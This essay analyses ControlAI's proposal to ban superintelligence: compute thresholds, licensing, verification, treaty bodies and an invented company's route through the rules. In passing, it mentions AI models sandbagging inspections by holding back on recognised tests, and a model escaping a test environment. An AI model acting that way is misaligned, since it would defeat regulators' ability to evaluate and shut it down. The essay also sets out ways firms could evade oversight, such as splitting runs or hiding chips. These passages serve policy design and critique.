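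MIRI takes its estimate of threefold a year from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and adds that the trend in more recent data appears to be much faster. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, published by ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for the cost of training GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It may have cost around $43,000 originally, and an equivalent costs about $73 today. That is a fall of nearly 600 times over about seven years, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Because the figures are in dollars, part of the saving must come from cheaper computing rather than better algorithms. The example supports an improvement of two or three times a year more than it supports six, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and may be a poor guide to large models.

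Leahy and Alfour use the example to argue against a ban on new data centres in the United States. They say that companies unable to build would put their money and talent into algorithms, and that existing data centres could then run ever stronger models, "potentially including ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The same argument applies equally to a fixed compute threshold, including ControlAI's.

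As ordinary training runs grow past 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator has to examine more harmless systems. At the same time, systems trained below the threshold start to have dangerous abilities.

### Lowering the threshold

Nearly everyone who proposes a compute threshold says it should be lowered as algorithms improve. Miotti's draft treaty would have the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its ban. At the rates above, the compute needed to train a given model could fall by a factor of three to six between two meetings. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work on training thresholds Scholefield and colleagues review, want revisions as often as every couple of months. In ControlAI's brief, an AI Safety Board would define the thresholds, so the legislature would not have to pass a new law for each change. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls updating perhaps the most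 important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering the systems it was written for.

Lowering the threshold to offset gains in efficiency works for a few years. If efficiency triples annually, a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall to 10²² after about 6.3 years to catch the same abilities, or after 3.9 years if efficiency improves sixfold annually. MIRI chose 10²² as its lower threshold because hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident, but a single H100 at 40% use can perform that many operations in under ten months. By then a regulator would be licensing jobs that someone could run at home on one chip.

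ControlAI wants its plan to hold for 20 years. If algorithmic efficiency trebled every year for that long, it would grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion, and the threshold would have to fall to around 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in three seconds. This is not a forecast, since there must be some minimum of compute below which no algorithm can produce a given ability, but no one knows where that minimum is. One commenter on MIRI's post thinks that superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on an H100, and concludes that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

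So the 20-year standard depends on algorithms improving much more slowly than they have so far. A commenter on ControlAI's announcement thought restrictions on large training runs would not slow them that much. The commenter called this the plan's primary weakness, because watching large data centres does little to stop people from improving algorithms. Much of that work consists of small experiments, and a limit on compute gives developers a new reason to run more of them.

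A ban on large training runs might, however, slow algorithmic progress. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and researchers find out by training a large one. If they can't, they may spend years on ideas that would have failed at scale and miss others that work only in large models. The historical record doesn't settle whether a ban would slow progress, because large runs have never been forbidden, and the largest ones grew several times over each year in the period behind the threefold estimate.

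A slowdown seems likely to me to be real but partial, and a partial one is not enough.

Even if efficiency rose by only 50% a year, it would grow about 3,300-fold over 20 years. The threshold would then have to fall to around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, an amount of compute one H100 can perform in three months at 40% utilization.

MIRI's agreement restricts research on algorithms rather than relying on algorithmic progress to slow. Monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could probably use only algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect. ControlAI's brief has no such restrictions. Its ban on AIs improving AIs would stop laboratories from automating the search for better algorithms, but people could keep looking for them.

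### Compute spent after training

A training threshold does not count the extra computation Miotti mentioned, which a model uses during inference, when it is answering. With more inference compute, a model can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best.

Scholefield and colleagues note disagreement about which compute a training threshold should count. Some would count only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. Others would also count the later stages, in which developers refine the model, and perhaps inference. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning. ControlAI does not say which stages its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers. If it covered only pre-training, a developer could stay under it by moving compute into the later stages.

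The compute licence fills part of the gap, since it depends on a data centre's speed, whatever the chips are doing. But a data centre can do a lot of inference while staying below the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it produces, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A data centre with just under 100 H100s would not need a licence. Running at a tenth of full speed, it could produce about 50,000 tokens a second, enough for a thousand copies of the model to work at once, each writing faster than any person can type.

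Aguirre's second limit, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, applies directly to inference, but it is a thousand times higher than ControlAI's compute threshold. It is meant to stop anyone from running one enormous AI at great speed, and it would not restrict the thousand copies. Aguirre also describes chips that perform a set amount of training or inference and then need new permission to continue, so that an authority could switch a model off by withholding that permission.

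### Distillation

Developers can also use distillation to transfer ability from a large model, the teacher, to a small one, the student. They put many questions to the teacher and train the student to reproduce its answers. Suppose the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student took 2 × 10²⁴. The student's own training compute is a fifth of ControlAI's threshold, though much of its ability comes from the compute used to train the teacher. Leahy and Alfour say that China has used public access to leading AI systems to distil versions that are nearly as strong.

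ControlAI's application licence might cover some of these cases, because it applies to developers who build on or modify a licensed model. However, a student model is a new model, and the brief does not make clear whether questioning a licensed model counts as building on it.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* closes this gap by counting toward a model's training compute every earlier computation that could have affected it, including the compute behind any AI that produced its training data. The student model in the example would then count as slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count leaves out earlier computation only where a person has significantly changed the material, and in doubtful cases the developer has to assume that the earlier computation affected the model.

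The definition is sound but would be hard to apply. An inspector can count a data centre's chips but cannot tell from a finished model which other models' answers it was trained on. Much of the text on the web now comes from chatbots, so a small developer who trained on it could unknowingly add the compute of several large models to its own total. Controlling access to the teacher model would limit distillation more reliably. A company can do this for a model it keeps on its own servers, but anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B and query them in private.

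## National licensing and its enforcement

ControlAI wants each country to have a regulator that grants the licences and enforces the four safety conditions. Britain and the United States had already opened government institutes to study and test AI models, and in its brief ControlAI asks governments to make such institutes independent and give them legal powers. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out in a commentary that Britain's institute, AISI, only does research and voluntary evaluations of companies' models.

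### The regulator

ControlAI worked out the American version in most detail, in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government signed by David Kasten. Congress would write the US institute into law and move it out of the Department of Commerce. Commissioners would run it, as they do the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The President would nominate them and choose the chair, and the Senate would confirm them. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one, and terms would be staggered. ControlAI would accept putting the institute in another civilian department, but advises against the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies because legal restrictions on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies.

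An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds, decide which capabilities matter for licensing, and order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications. Its expert staff would hear from industry, the military and the intelligence agencies. A Scientific Advisory Group, drawn from leading universities, would advise the Board on what new systems can do. ControlAI does not explain who appoints the Board or whether the commissioners can overrule it. A company facing a shutdown order would surely raise both questions in court.

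The regulator's independence is also less secure than it looks. Staggered terms protect commissioners only if the President cannot dismiss them, and ControlAI proposes no protection against dismissal. ControlAI suggests funding the regulator with fees from the companies it oversees, as the Food and Drug Administration does, partly so that applicants get prompt decisions. But the FDA collects fees from a large industry, while only a few companies train models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If the regulator denied all their applications, it would lose much of its income, including later fees from firms that build products on their models.

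ControlAI has since proposed a different design for Britain. Its 2026 draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would give the powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate enforcement to a public authority. The bill includes no licences or independent regulator. A minister can act quickly and answers to Parliament, but also belongs to a government that may be seeking investment from the companies the bill would regulate.

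### One company's path through the licences

Suppose Ostrel, an invented company, wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold for a training licence. It owns no data centre, so it plans to rent 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, the run would take about 72 days.

Ostrel first applies for a **training licence** by submitting detailed plans for managing the risks of developing the model and deploying it for its intended use, including procedures for shutting it down if the risk becomes unacceptable. ControlAI wants these plans to match the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. Companies wrote their own safety frameworks to meet those commitments, so Ostrel might submit the one it already has. That would be awkward because Miotti complained in 2023 that companies were writing their own rules, though the regulator could now reject the framework and refuse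 the licence. Approval is never automatic at this stage. ControlAI proposes no deadline for the decision and no right of appeal, both of which would matter to a company with 20,000 chips on reserve.

The cloud provider needs a **compute licence**, because 20,000 H100s are about two hundred times the threshold for data centres. To qualify, it must track its hardware and check who its customers are, and the regulator can refuse a provider that does neither. If Ostrel built its own data centre, it would need both licences. The provider would presumably ask to see Ostrel's training licence before renting it the chips, but ControlAI doesn't explicitly require this.

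The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its fifteenth day. In the American version, the regulator monitors development as it happens and can set standards for cybersecurity, physical security, reliability and protection against disloyal staff. The Board could order Ostrel to stop.

After training the model, Ostrel tests it for dangerous abilities, compares it with remote workers, and presents its safety justification. None of the three licences is tied to this step. ControlAI's training licence resembles a scheme described in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in which a developer gets a single licence before development begins and must meet further requirements during training and deployment to keep it. The regulator makes its main decision before the model exists, when it knows least about the model's abilities. If the tests go badly, it has to revoke a licence or enforce one of the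 prohibitions. A separate release licence would let the regulator withhold permission after testing, when it knows more about the model.

Once the regulator is satisfied, Ostrel sells access to its model to a firm that makes software for insurers. The firm needs an **application licence**. In the American version, it declares how and in which sectors it will use the model. Its first product reads claim forms and drafts replies. Under ControlAI's general brief, approval is automatic because the product adds nothing significant to the model's capabilities. For automatic approval, the American version also requires the application to be substantially similar to an existing licence. The first claims assistant on the market might therefore need a full review, while later ones would be approved automatically. The firm would still need any approval that insurance regulators require.

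A year later, the firm retrains the model on old claims and lets it run code and pay claimants without human approval. If that counts as a significant upgrade in capability, the regulator must review the product and can refuse it. ControlAI does not say who decides which upgrades are significant. Leaving that decision to the firm would be a mistake, because the firm would save months by calling the upgrade minor.

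ControlAI also wants to license applications so that the regulator can see all of a model's uses together. Some members of Congress would rather regulate AI sector by sector, with medical regulators handling medical AI and so on. ControlAI worries that a company could then develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use.

### Tracking customers and chips

ControlAI wants cloud providers to make "know-your-customer" checks similar to those required of banks. Under its British bill, a provider that the Home Secretary designates would record each customer's identity, how much computing power the customer received and, as far as it knew, what the computing power was for. At set intervals, the provider would report its total capacity and the shares that went to its largest customers. All providers, designated or not, would have to report a customer they suspected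 of using their chips to commit an offence under the act.

A provider can first check how many chip-hours a customer has used, without looking at any code. An H100 running at full speed needs about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a customer who has used fewer chip-hours than that cannot have crossed the training threshold on those chips. Ostrel's run takes nearly 35 million chip-hours. A customer above 2.8 million may only be running a popular chatbot, so the provider has to find out whether it is training a model.

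The compute licence also requires "hardware tracking", which ControlAI leaves undefined. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance proposals, describes how a government could keep a register of the main owners of AI chips. Nvidia would declare who buys its chips, and cloud companies such as AWS would declare who rents them. The regulator could then compare the declarations. If Nvidia had sold a data centre 25,000 chips and the data centre accounted for only 20,000, an inspector would have a reason to visit.

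The 2024 plan also mentions controls built into chips. Engineers have proposed chips that need fresh permission after a set amount of work, and chips that limit how fast a model can run, for instance by connecting only to approved hardware. Others would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute that went into a model. Ostrel could use this proof to show that it had trained the model it described in its application. But manufacturers have already sold many chips without these controls, so for years the regulator would have to rely mostly on registers and inspections.

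### Shutdowns

Ostrel's licence application must explain how it would shut down its own system. The 2024 plan also asks cloud providers to have shutdown mechanisms, so that someone could stop a run even if Ostrel refused or had lost control of the model.

Under the British bill, the Home Secretary could send a company a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that it had broken the law or was likely to, and that carrying on would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction, even without a breach, if a model's dangerous abilities were approaching a level that threatened national security. The direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament the reasons. Allowing action without a breach fits ControlAI's view of the danger, because a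 company could follow every rule and still find that its model had abilities nobody expected.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal drawn up with the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister order whole data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI describes this as a last resort, which makes sense because hospitals and banks may have systems in the same building. Neither power would do much about a model that people had already downloaded, since the copies could run in other data centres or abroad.

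The US government has found a way to force companies to withdraw models without setting up a licensing regulator. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic remove its Fable and Mythos models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The Department of Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without the usual public consultation, according to Lawfare. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

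An export-control letter is faster than anything ControlAI proposes, but it is a poor substitute for a regulator because export law is designed to control who may receive a technology, not whether a company may train a model. A company that gets such a letter has also had no published threshold to plan around.

### Penalties

Under the 2024 plan, the regulator could penalise violations by stopping a training run or a whole project, permanently revoking a licence, removing the team responsible or prosecuting individuals. In extreme cases, the state could dissolve the company and auction its assets. ControlAI's brief adds the power to delete AI systems that break the prohibitions.

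Under the British bill, an individual who deliberately or recklessly works towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day the offence continues. Ostrel, with an imagined turnover of £2 billion, could be fined up to £200 million at first and about £274,000 for each further day. Enabling AI systems to do AI research with material autonomy would carry the same maximum penalties.

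A life sentence is more likely to deter a company's directors than a fine of a tenth of its turnover, which a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might treat as a business expense. The bill extends criminal liability to anyone partly responsible for a company's offence. To avoid liability, individuals would have to prove that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid involvement. An engineer who had suspicions and kept quiet would struggle to prove this. To encourage people to speak up, the Home Secretary would have to set up a self-reporting scheme for accidents and protect whistleblowers from prosecution and retaliation.

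(The draft could do with another edit. It sets a fine for developers who ignore the required precautions, but the clause cites the wrong subsection, which instead obliges the Home Secretary to review a safety assessment.)

ControlAI has also changed its position on what should happen to an offender's equipment. The 2024 plan called for an auction, which would pay creditors but might pass thousands of chips to another company with the same ambitions. Under the British bill, a court would confiscate anything relevant to the offence, including the model, its training data and the hardware, and order it destroyed unless investigators needed it as evidence. Destroying a dangerous model is clearly right, but destroying the chips seems wasteful when a licensed data centre could use them under supervision.

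### Splitting the run

If the regulator refuses Ostrel's licence, Ostrel could train the model anyway by dividing the run into six parts of about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each below the threshold. After twelve days it would save the model, declare the run finished, and start a "new" run from the saved copy. This would barely affect the model's quality, because developers routinely save a model during training and resume later. Ostrel could also train several smaller models at the same time and merge them, but the result might be worse.

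Under ControlAI's wording, the training licence applies to developers who aim to train *models* above the threshold, so Ostrel could not honestly treat one model as six. The regulator would still have to notice if it did. If Ostrel ran all six parts with one provider, the customer register would show nearly 35 million chip-hours. To stay below 2.8 million chip-hours with each provider, it would need 13 of them, and each would see a customer rent 20,000 chips for less than six days. That should raise suspicion, but only a regulator who combined the 13 registers would see the whole run.

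The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should apply based on characteristics of the company, such as its total annual spending on AI research or compute, rather than those of each model. Splitting a training run would not affect this trigger. If chips cost $2 an hour to rent, Ostrel's run costs about $69 million however it divides the work. Ostrel might then try to divide itself into several companies, so the rule would have to count affiliates together. Spending would also be a poor replacement for the training threshold, because a large company can spend heavily on AI and train nothing dangerous. It would work better as a second trigger that the regulator uses to decide whose records to examine.

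### Hidden chips and convincing paperwork

Ostrel could also avoid licensed data centres. A cluster small enough to need no compute licence would be far too slow, so Ostrel would need a larger one. About 1,600 chips at 40% utilization would finish in six months. The chips alone would draw about 1.1 megawatts, which an industrial site could use without attracting attention. Ostrel might buy them through intermediaries, smuggle them in, or use chips bought before the register existed.

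A register of new sales would miss those older chips, so the regulator would have to start with a census of existing ones and require owners to report resales, losses and scrapped equipment. Under the British bill, inspectors could enter business premises if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, but the Home Secretary would first need to know where to look. A tip from an employee may be the most likely way to find a cluster of this size.

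Ostrel might also get its licence honestly and then hide what it learns. The 2024 plan draws on industries such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where companies run their own oversight committees, review boards and compliance training. These produce a lot of documents, and an auditor who reads nothing else might approve a model that the company has tested badly or described misleadingly.

The inspection powers in the British bill are better than a paper audit. Inspectors could operate and test the model, exclude company staff except when technical help was needed, and forbid the company to keep the test questions or detailed results. Ostrel could not then train its next model to pass the same tests. Inspectors would still have trouble with sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could. If Ostrel had trained the model to do this, a whistleblower might reveal it. If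 the model recognised tests and held back without anyone intending it, Ostrel's staff might not know either, and a clean inspection report would be falsely reassuring.

### The 2025 red-teaming sprint

In June 2025, Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a sprint with ControlAI to "red-team" the plan, or look for ways it could fail. Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined six of the plan's policies. His abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, criticizes the plan for vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities, an inequitable licensing framework, too few incentives for states to join, and no preparation for rare, extreme events.

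The complaint about definitions is easy to confirm, because the meaning of a "major" role in AI research or a "significant" capability upgrade could be disputed in court for months. The complaint about equity is harder to assess, because the abstract doesn't identify who is treated unfairly. Small organisations are one plausible group. A university with 150 H100s would need a compute licence, and the tracking and customer checks that go with it, even though its cluster would take more than five years at 40% utilization to reach the training threshold. A large cloud company could spread the same paperwork over a million chips. If this is the problem, the regulator could fix it with lower fees and a simpler licence for small clusters.

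Giftson proposed two remedies. The first was to begin oversight at the chip factory, which would help regulators find hidden clusters by letting them track each chip to its owner. This would not cover chips already in use, and a country that makes no advanced chips would need help from one that does. The second was a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. The moratorium may differ less from ControlAI's plan than it appears to, because the plan's ban on unbounded AIs would already stop general models for which nobody can make a safety case. Giftson conceded that even with these changes the plan could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

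In a one-sentence comment, the reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out two points, sandbagging and the lack of incentives for states to join the treaty in Phase 0. The sprint is dated 13 June and the project 14 June, so Giftson had very little time to do research or consult specialists. The project is useful as a list of places to check, but it is weak evidence that any particular fault would make the plan fail, and there is no argument in the abstract to support its claim of technical unsoundness.

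Another participant examined how the plan would work under China's political system and later expanded the entry into a longer essay. Tolga Bilge and David Kasten commented on the drafts, so ControlAI at least engaged with its critics. The British bill of the following year has much longer definitions than the brief. It also addresses unfair burdens by requiring the cost of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk a developer's work creates. It is unclear whether the sprint influenced either change.

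## The treaty and the international bodies

A national ban on superintelligence does little for the country that adopts it if a laboratory abroad can keep developing it. Scholefield and colleagues write that researchers also want international agreements because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation, and because states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. Under ControlAI's plan, states would sign a treaty committing them to the same prohibitions in Phase 0, then build permanent institutions in Phase 1 to hold one another to it.

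### What a state would take on

The Phase 0 treaty mostly commits a state to domestic measures. The state would have to write the four safety conditions into law, license large training runs and data centres, and give a regulator the power to enforce these rules. *Local detours on a narrow path*, the essay that grew out of the 2025 red-teaming entry on China, quotes the plan's further requirement that regulators have "adequate independence from political decision-making". Even ControlAI's British bill might not meet this requirement, because it gives the main powers to the Home Secretary. Britain would at least have to delegate those powers to a public authority that ministers could not overrule.

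*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted by Miotti and Wasil in 2023, shows how such promises might look in legal language. Each state undertakes to ban training above the higher of two compute thresholds and to regulate developers between the two. Examples of suitable rules for the middle tier include information security, estimates of accident probability, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Because these are only examples, one state could demand a thorough audit while another accepted a short report, and both could claim to comply.

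Phase 1 would oblige states to let outsiders check on them and to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading. Miotti calls the second obligation non-proliferation, after the nuclear term. In the Future of Life Institute interview he reasons that every additional government or group with such a system adds another chance of misuse or accident. A state that limits itself while others rush ahead will also start to question its own limits. Once a model was powerful enough to be dangerous, non-proliferation would require a government to forbid its companies to release the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

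Some people oppose such controls because they fear global surveillance, but Miotti argues that controlling a few large sites now would help governments protect privacy. If every house contained a technology as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, he says, preventing a disaster would require far more surveillance than exists today. This is a good argument as long as dangerous training needs a large site. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller clusters, which might lead to the same surveillance anyway.

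If the international institutions belong to Phase 1, the Phase 0 treaty would presumably take effect before an international inspectorate existed, and states would have to rely on their own intelligence services to detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention, one of Miotti's precedents, shows the danger. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Miotti acknowledges such defections but points out that very few biological weapons have ever been used. That is less reassuring for superintelligence, since by his own account a single success in building it would be enough to cause catastrophe.

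### The International AI Safety Commission

Miotti calls the oversight body the International AI Safety Commission and models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The Commission would track the world's stock of computing power, check that every member has a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions, and help members monitor each other. It would supervise governments, so a company like Ostrel would still apply for a licence to its national regulator, whose work the Commission would check.

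The choice of institutional model matters most for who makes decisions. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's Director General, who takes suspected breaches to its 35-state Board of Governors. The board usually decides by majority and can refer a state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. Member states fund the agency, with contributions based largely on their wealth.

An AI commission that copied these rules would have trouble with the United States and China, its two most important members. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so neither would have to fear a referral. Each would also pay a large share of the Commission's budget and could leave it short of money by withholding payment. The IAEA manages under these rules partly because it rarely has to confront the strongest states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which choose which of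 their civilian sites to open to inspectors. The AI Commission would most need to inspect the strongest states. It would need voting rules that let a majority find the United States or China in breach, and both countries would have to accept those rules in advance.

Somebody must also be able to change the compute limits, since better algorithms make any fixed limit too lax. In the 2023 draft, the member states would review the ban together at a yearly meeting, while ControlAI's later brief lets a national AI Safety Board define the thresholds for licences. Both can apply if the treaty's limit is a minimum standard that a national board may tighten but not loosen. It would also make sense for the international limit to be easier to lower than to raise. A commission that learned of a sudden gain in efficiency would have to lower the limit within weeks, which is too fast for a diplomatic conference.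 Raising it could wait until a large majority of states agreed, because otherwise a state whose companies were close to the limit would have every reason to bargain for a higher one.

### How one state would check another

ControlAI still treats verification as central. According to a tracker's record of ControlAI's recommendations, its 2026 campaign in Canada asked the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. Miotti goes further in the interview, saying that states should sometimes verify without trusting each other at all.

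A check might begin when a state declares 400,000 AI chips in twelve data centres, but manufacturers have records of shipping 430,000 there. The missing 30,000 could have broken down, or a dealer could have sold them abroad. They could also be in a hidden data centre, where at 40% utilization they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days. The Commission would ask for an explanation and then send inspectors. Few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so the manufacturers' records could be fairly complete for new chips, but much less complete for chips that have been resold several times.

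Inspectors could also look for undeclared data centres. Large ones use a lot of electricity and give off other signs that outsiders can detect. Miotti would be content to start with what he calls "old-timey" monitoring, by inspectors who turn up with a bag. He thinks that governments too easily treat technology as the bottleneck, and that they first need a political agreement and an institution, after which better instruments can follow.

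It is harder to find out what the chips in a declared data centre are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and run a chatbot the next. Miotti favours chips with built-in monitors, of the kind that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and others are working on. Inspectors could use the monitors to check whether a training run was authorised, whether the developer's licence was still valid and how much compute the run had used. Miotti says this would give states far more insight into each other's AI than they have into each other's nuclear programmes. He is probably right about chips that have the monitor, but chips without it would need cruder checks.

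For those, the plan includes a limit on the total computing power in any one data centre. Miotti describes it as fairly high and says that states could enforce it at once, with no new technology. The limit is meant to guarantee a minimum "breakout time". In nuclear diplomacy, this is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to break the rules. For AI it would be the time needed to finish a forbidden training run:

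breakout time = compute of the forbidden run ÷ computing speed actually achieved

Suppose, with invented figures, that states limit each data centre to 10,000 H100s and that a forbidden training run takes 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilization, one data centre would need about 7.9 years to finish the run. To finish in six months, a government would need almost 159,000 chips, so it would have to smuggle in nearly 150,000 more. Yearly inspections would be sure to catch the 7.9-year run. To be sure of catching the six-month run, inspectors would have to visit more than twice a year or detect the extra chips on their way in.

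The margin can also shrink quickly. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same data centre could train an equally capable model in ten and a half months. Ten legal data centres working together could finish the original run in about nine and a half. When Docker, the interviewer, asked about a hundred data centres working together, Miotti replied that spreading a run over the internet is inefficient because the chips have to exchange information constantly, and that a strong monitoring regime could deal with any remaining risk. Spreading a run will become more efficient if engineers learn to train models with less communication. The Commission would therefore have to calculate breakout times for groups of data centres as well as single ones, and lower the limit as algorithms improve.

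An inspector who can tell what a data centre is computing may also learn about a company's products or a government's weapons research. A state can cite this risk to refuse access, whether or not it is cheating. This is a good reason to prefer monitors that report only a few facts about a run, if both sides can be sure that nobody has tampered with them.

### Disputes, violators and states that never sign

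States may disagree in good faith about whether one state's model escaped from a test environment harmlessly or whether the escape was a breakout. Miotti would leave such questions to outside inspectors and the courts, which works best inside a country. No national court could settle a dispute between the United States and China, and inspectors who both gather the evidence and rule on it would soon be accused of bias.

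The treaty therefore needs a body separate from the inspectorate to hear disputes, either a tribunal or a council of member states. A tribunal could apply the same definitions to everyone and build up precedents, which would help with vague terms such as a "major" role in AI research. But a forbidden training run on 200,000 chips could finish before a tribunal ruled on it, so the Commission would need the power to order a pause before the state argued its case.

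Miotti proposes sanctions for proven violators. These could take effect quickly, because a state cut off from new chips would fall behind as its old ones aged. They would do less against a state that makes its own chips or has already hidden enough of them for a single training run.

The treaty would not bind a state that never signs, but members could refuse to sell it chips and withhold whatever the joint research project produces. Miotti hopes that these measures, together with the danger to every country, will persuade most states to join. If they don't, he says, the alternative to cooperation is war, since one country would have to force the others to stop, and "forcing a nuclear power is quite tricky". He offers this as a reason to try cooperation first, but he is also admitting that sanctions are the last peaceful measure and that nobody has a good answer to a nuclear-armed state willing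 to endure them.

### GUARD

GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would be run jointly by member states. Miotti likens it to a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. GUARD could exceed some of the limits that bind everyone else and do more advanced AI research than private companies, under the kind of security that governments use for military secrets. The prohibition on superintelligence would apparently still apply to it, since Miotti describes its product as transformative AI that people can control, such as a more powerful AlphaFold covering most of chemistry and biology.

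His main argument for GUARD is that it gives governments a legitimate way to pursue powerful AI. A government that wants this technology but is barred from building it alone will be tempted to cheat, and might create superintelligence by accident or on purpose. A joint project lets it take part in the research openly, alongside the rivals it would otherwise be racing. The project also puts the riskiest work in one place, where inspectors know to look, and gives members something in return for their restraint.

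It is uncertain how much signatories would benefit. Docker put himself in the position of Nigeria deciding whether to sign, and asked whether the benefits would ever arrive if most advances could also do harm. Miotti agreed that an improved AlphaFold could help someone design a pathogen. GUARD would therefore release only what had proved safe by design, or use restricted channels, such as sharing a system only with member governments. This would make it very different from CERN, whose founding convention requires it to make its results generally available and rules out military work. A commenter on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues offered a closer comparison, calling GUARD a variant of the Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors.

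The same commenter suggested that GUARD could raise money by selling shares and charging subscriptions for its models, which might win over the AI industry and make GUARD more productive. This would be a mistake, because shareholders would want GUARD to release products early and win customers, and a public project is supposed to be free of that pressure. Contributions from member states, which fund CERN, would take longer to arrange but would let GUARD spend a year on a result that nobody can sell.

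### The objection to an exempt laboratory

For the 2023 version of the joint laboratory, Miotti proposed in *Taking control* that nobody should train a model above the moratorium threshold "except within MAGIC", the international consortium. One objection is that this exemption conflicts with his reason for the moratorium, which is that nobody knows how to control such a model, including scientists from many countries working in a secure building. If the model would escape from a company and kill everyone, it could do the same from MAGIC, so the exemption would only change who was responsible.

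The case for a single guarded laboratory is that it can work slowly because it has no competitor, and that somebody has to study dangerous things to learn how to defend against them. The world already lets two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep stocks of the smallpox virus, and nobody concludes from this that smallpox is harmless. But that arrangement depends on containment that works. Miotti fears that no containment would work for superintelligence, and a laboratory without competitors can still make a fatal mistake.

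The 2024 design resolves part of the objection. GUARD would not open until Phase 1, after the prohibitions were in place, and it would aim to build transformative AI, so ControlAI no longer claims that superintelligence is too dangerous for everyone except an international team. The design also separates enforcement from AI development, which MAGIC would have combined. MAGIC would have enforced a limit from which it was exempt, whereas the Commission could inspect GUARD as it would anyone else, if the states running both bodies allowed it.

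GUARD would be no better than a company at predicting what its first model beyond the private limits could do, and the science that might make such predictions possible belongs to Phase 2. This makes it hard to decide whether the ban on unbounded AIs should apply to GUARD. If it does, GUARD cannot train a large general model until someone can make a safety case for one, and for years its special status would be useful mainly for narrow systems. If GUARD is exempt, the ban would not cover its models, even though ControlAI designed the rule for systems nobody understands.

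GUARD could avoid the contradiction by starting with narrow systems and small experiments on measuring intelligence, and moving to larger models only as its predictions improved. This would be a real research programme and would fit the AlphaFold example well, but it would be harder to reconcile with Miotti's hope that GUARD will automate some of the world's labour, which calls for more general systems.

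A fixed ceiling would make the restraint easier to believe. Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposals with one. Bilge's treaty would forbid even its joint laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would let a joint laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, but would ban models of "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls exist. Bilge's limit is easier to check, because under the other proposal everyone would have to argue about what counts as unacceptable. Whichever ceiling is used, GUARD's tests alone should not decide when it rises. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AISI said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

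### MIRI's agreement and Plan A

MIRI avoids the exemption problem by proposing no exempt laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), written by MIRI staff, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence until people can deal with the danger, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out fifteen articles. The agreement bans all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, including any by a body like GUARD. It also bans post-training (refining an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, the smallest that the agreement covers, would take about six months to reach that limit at 40% utilization.

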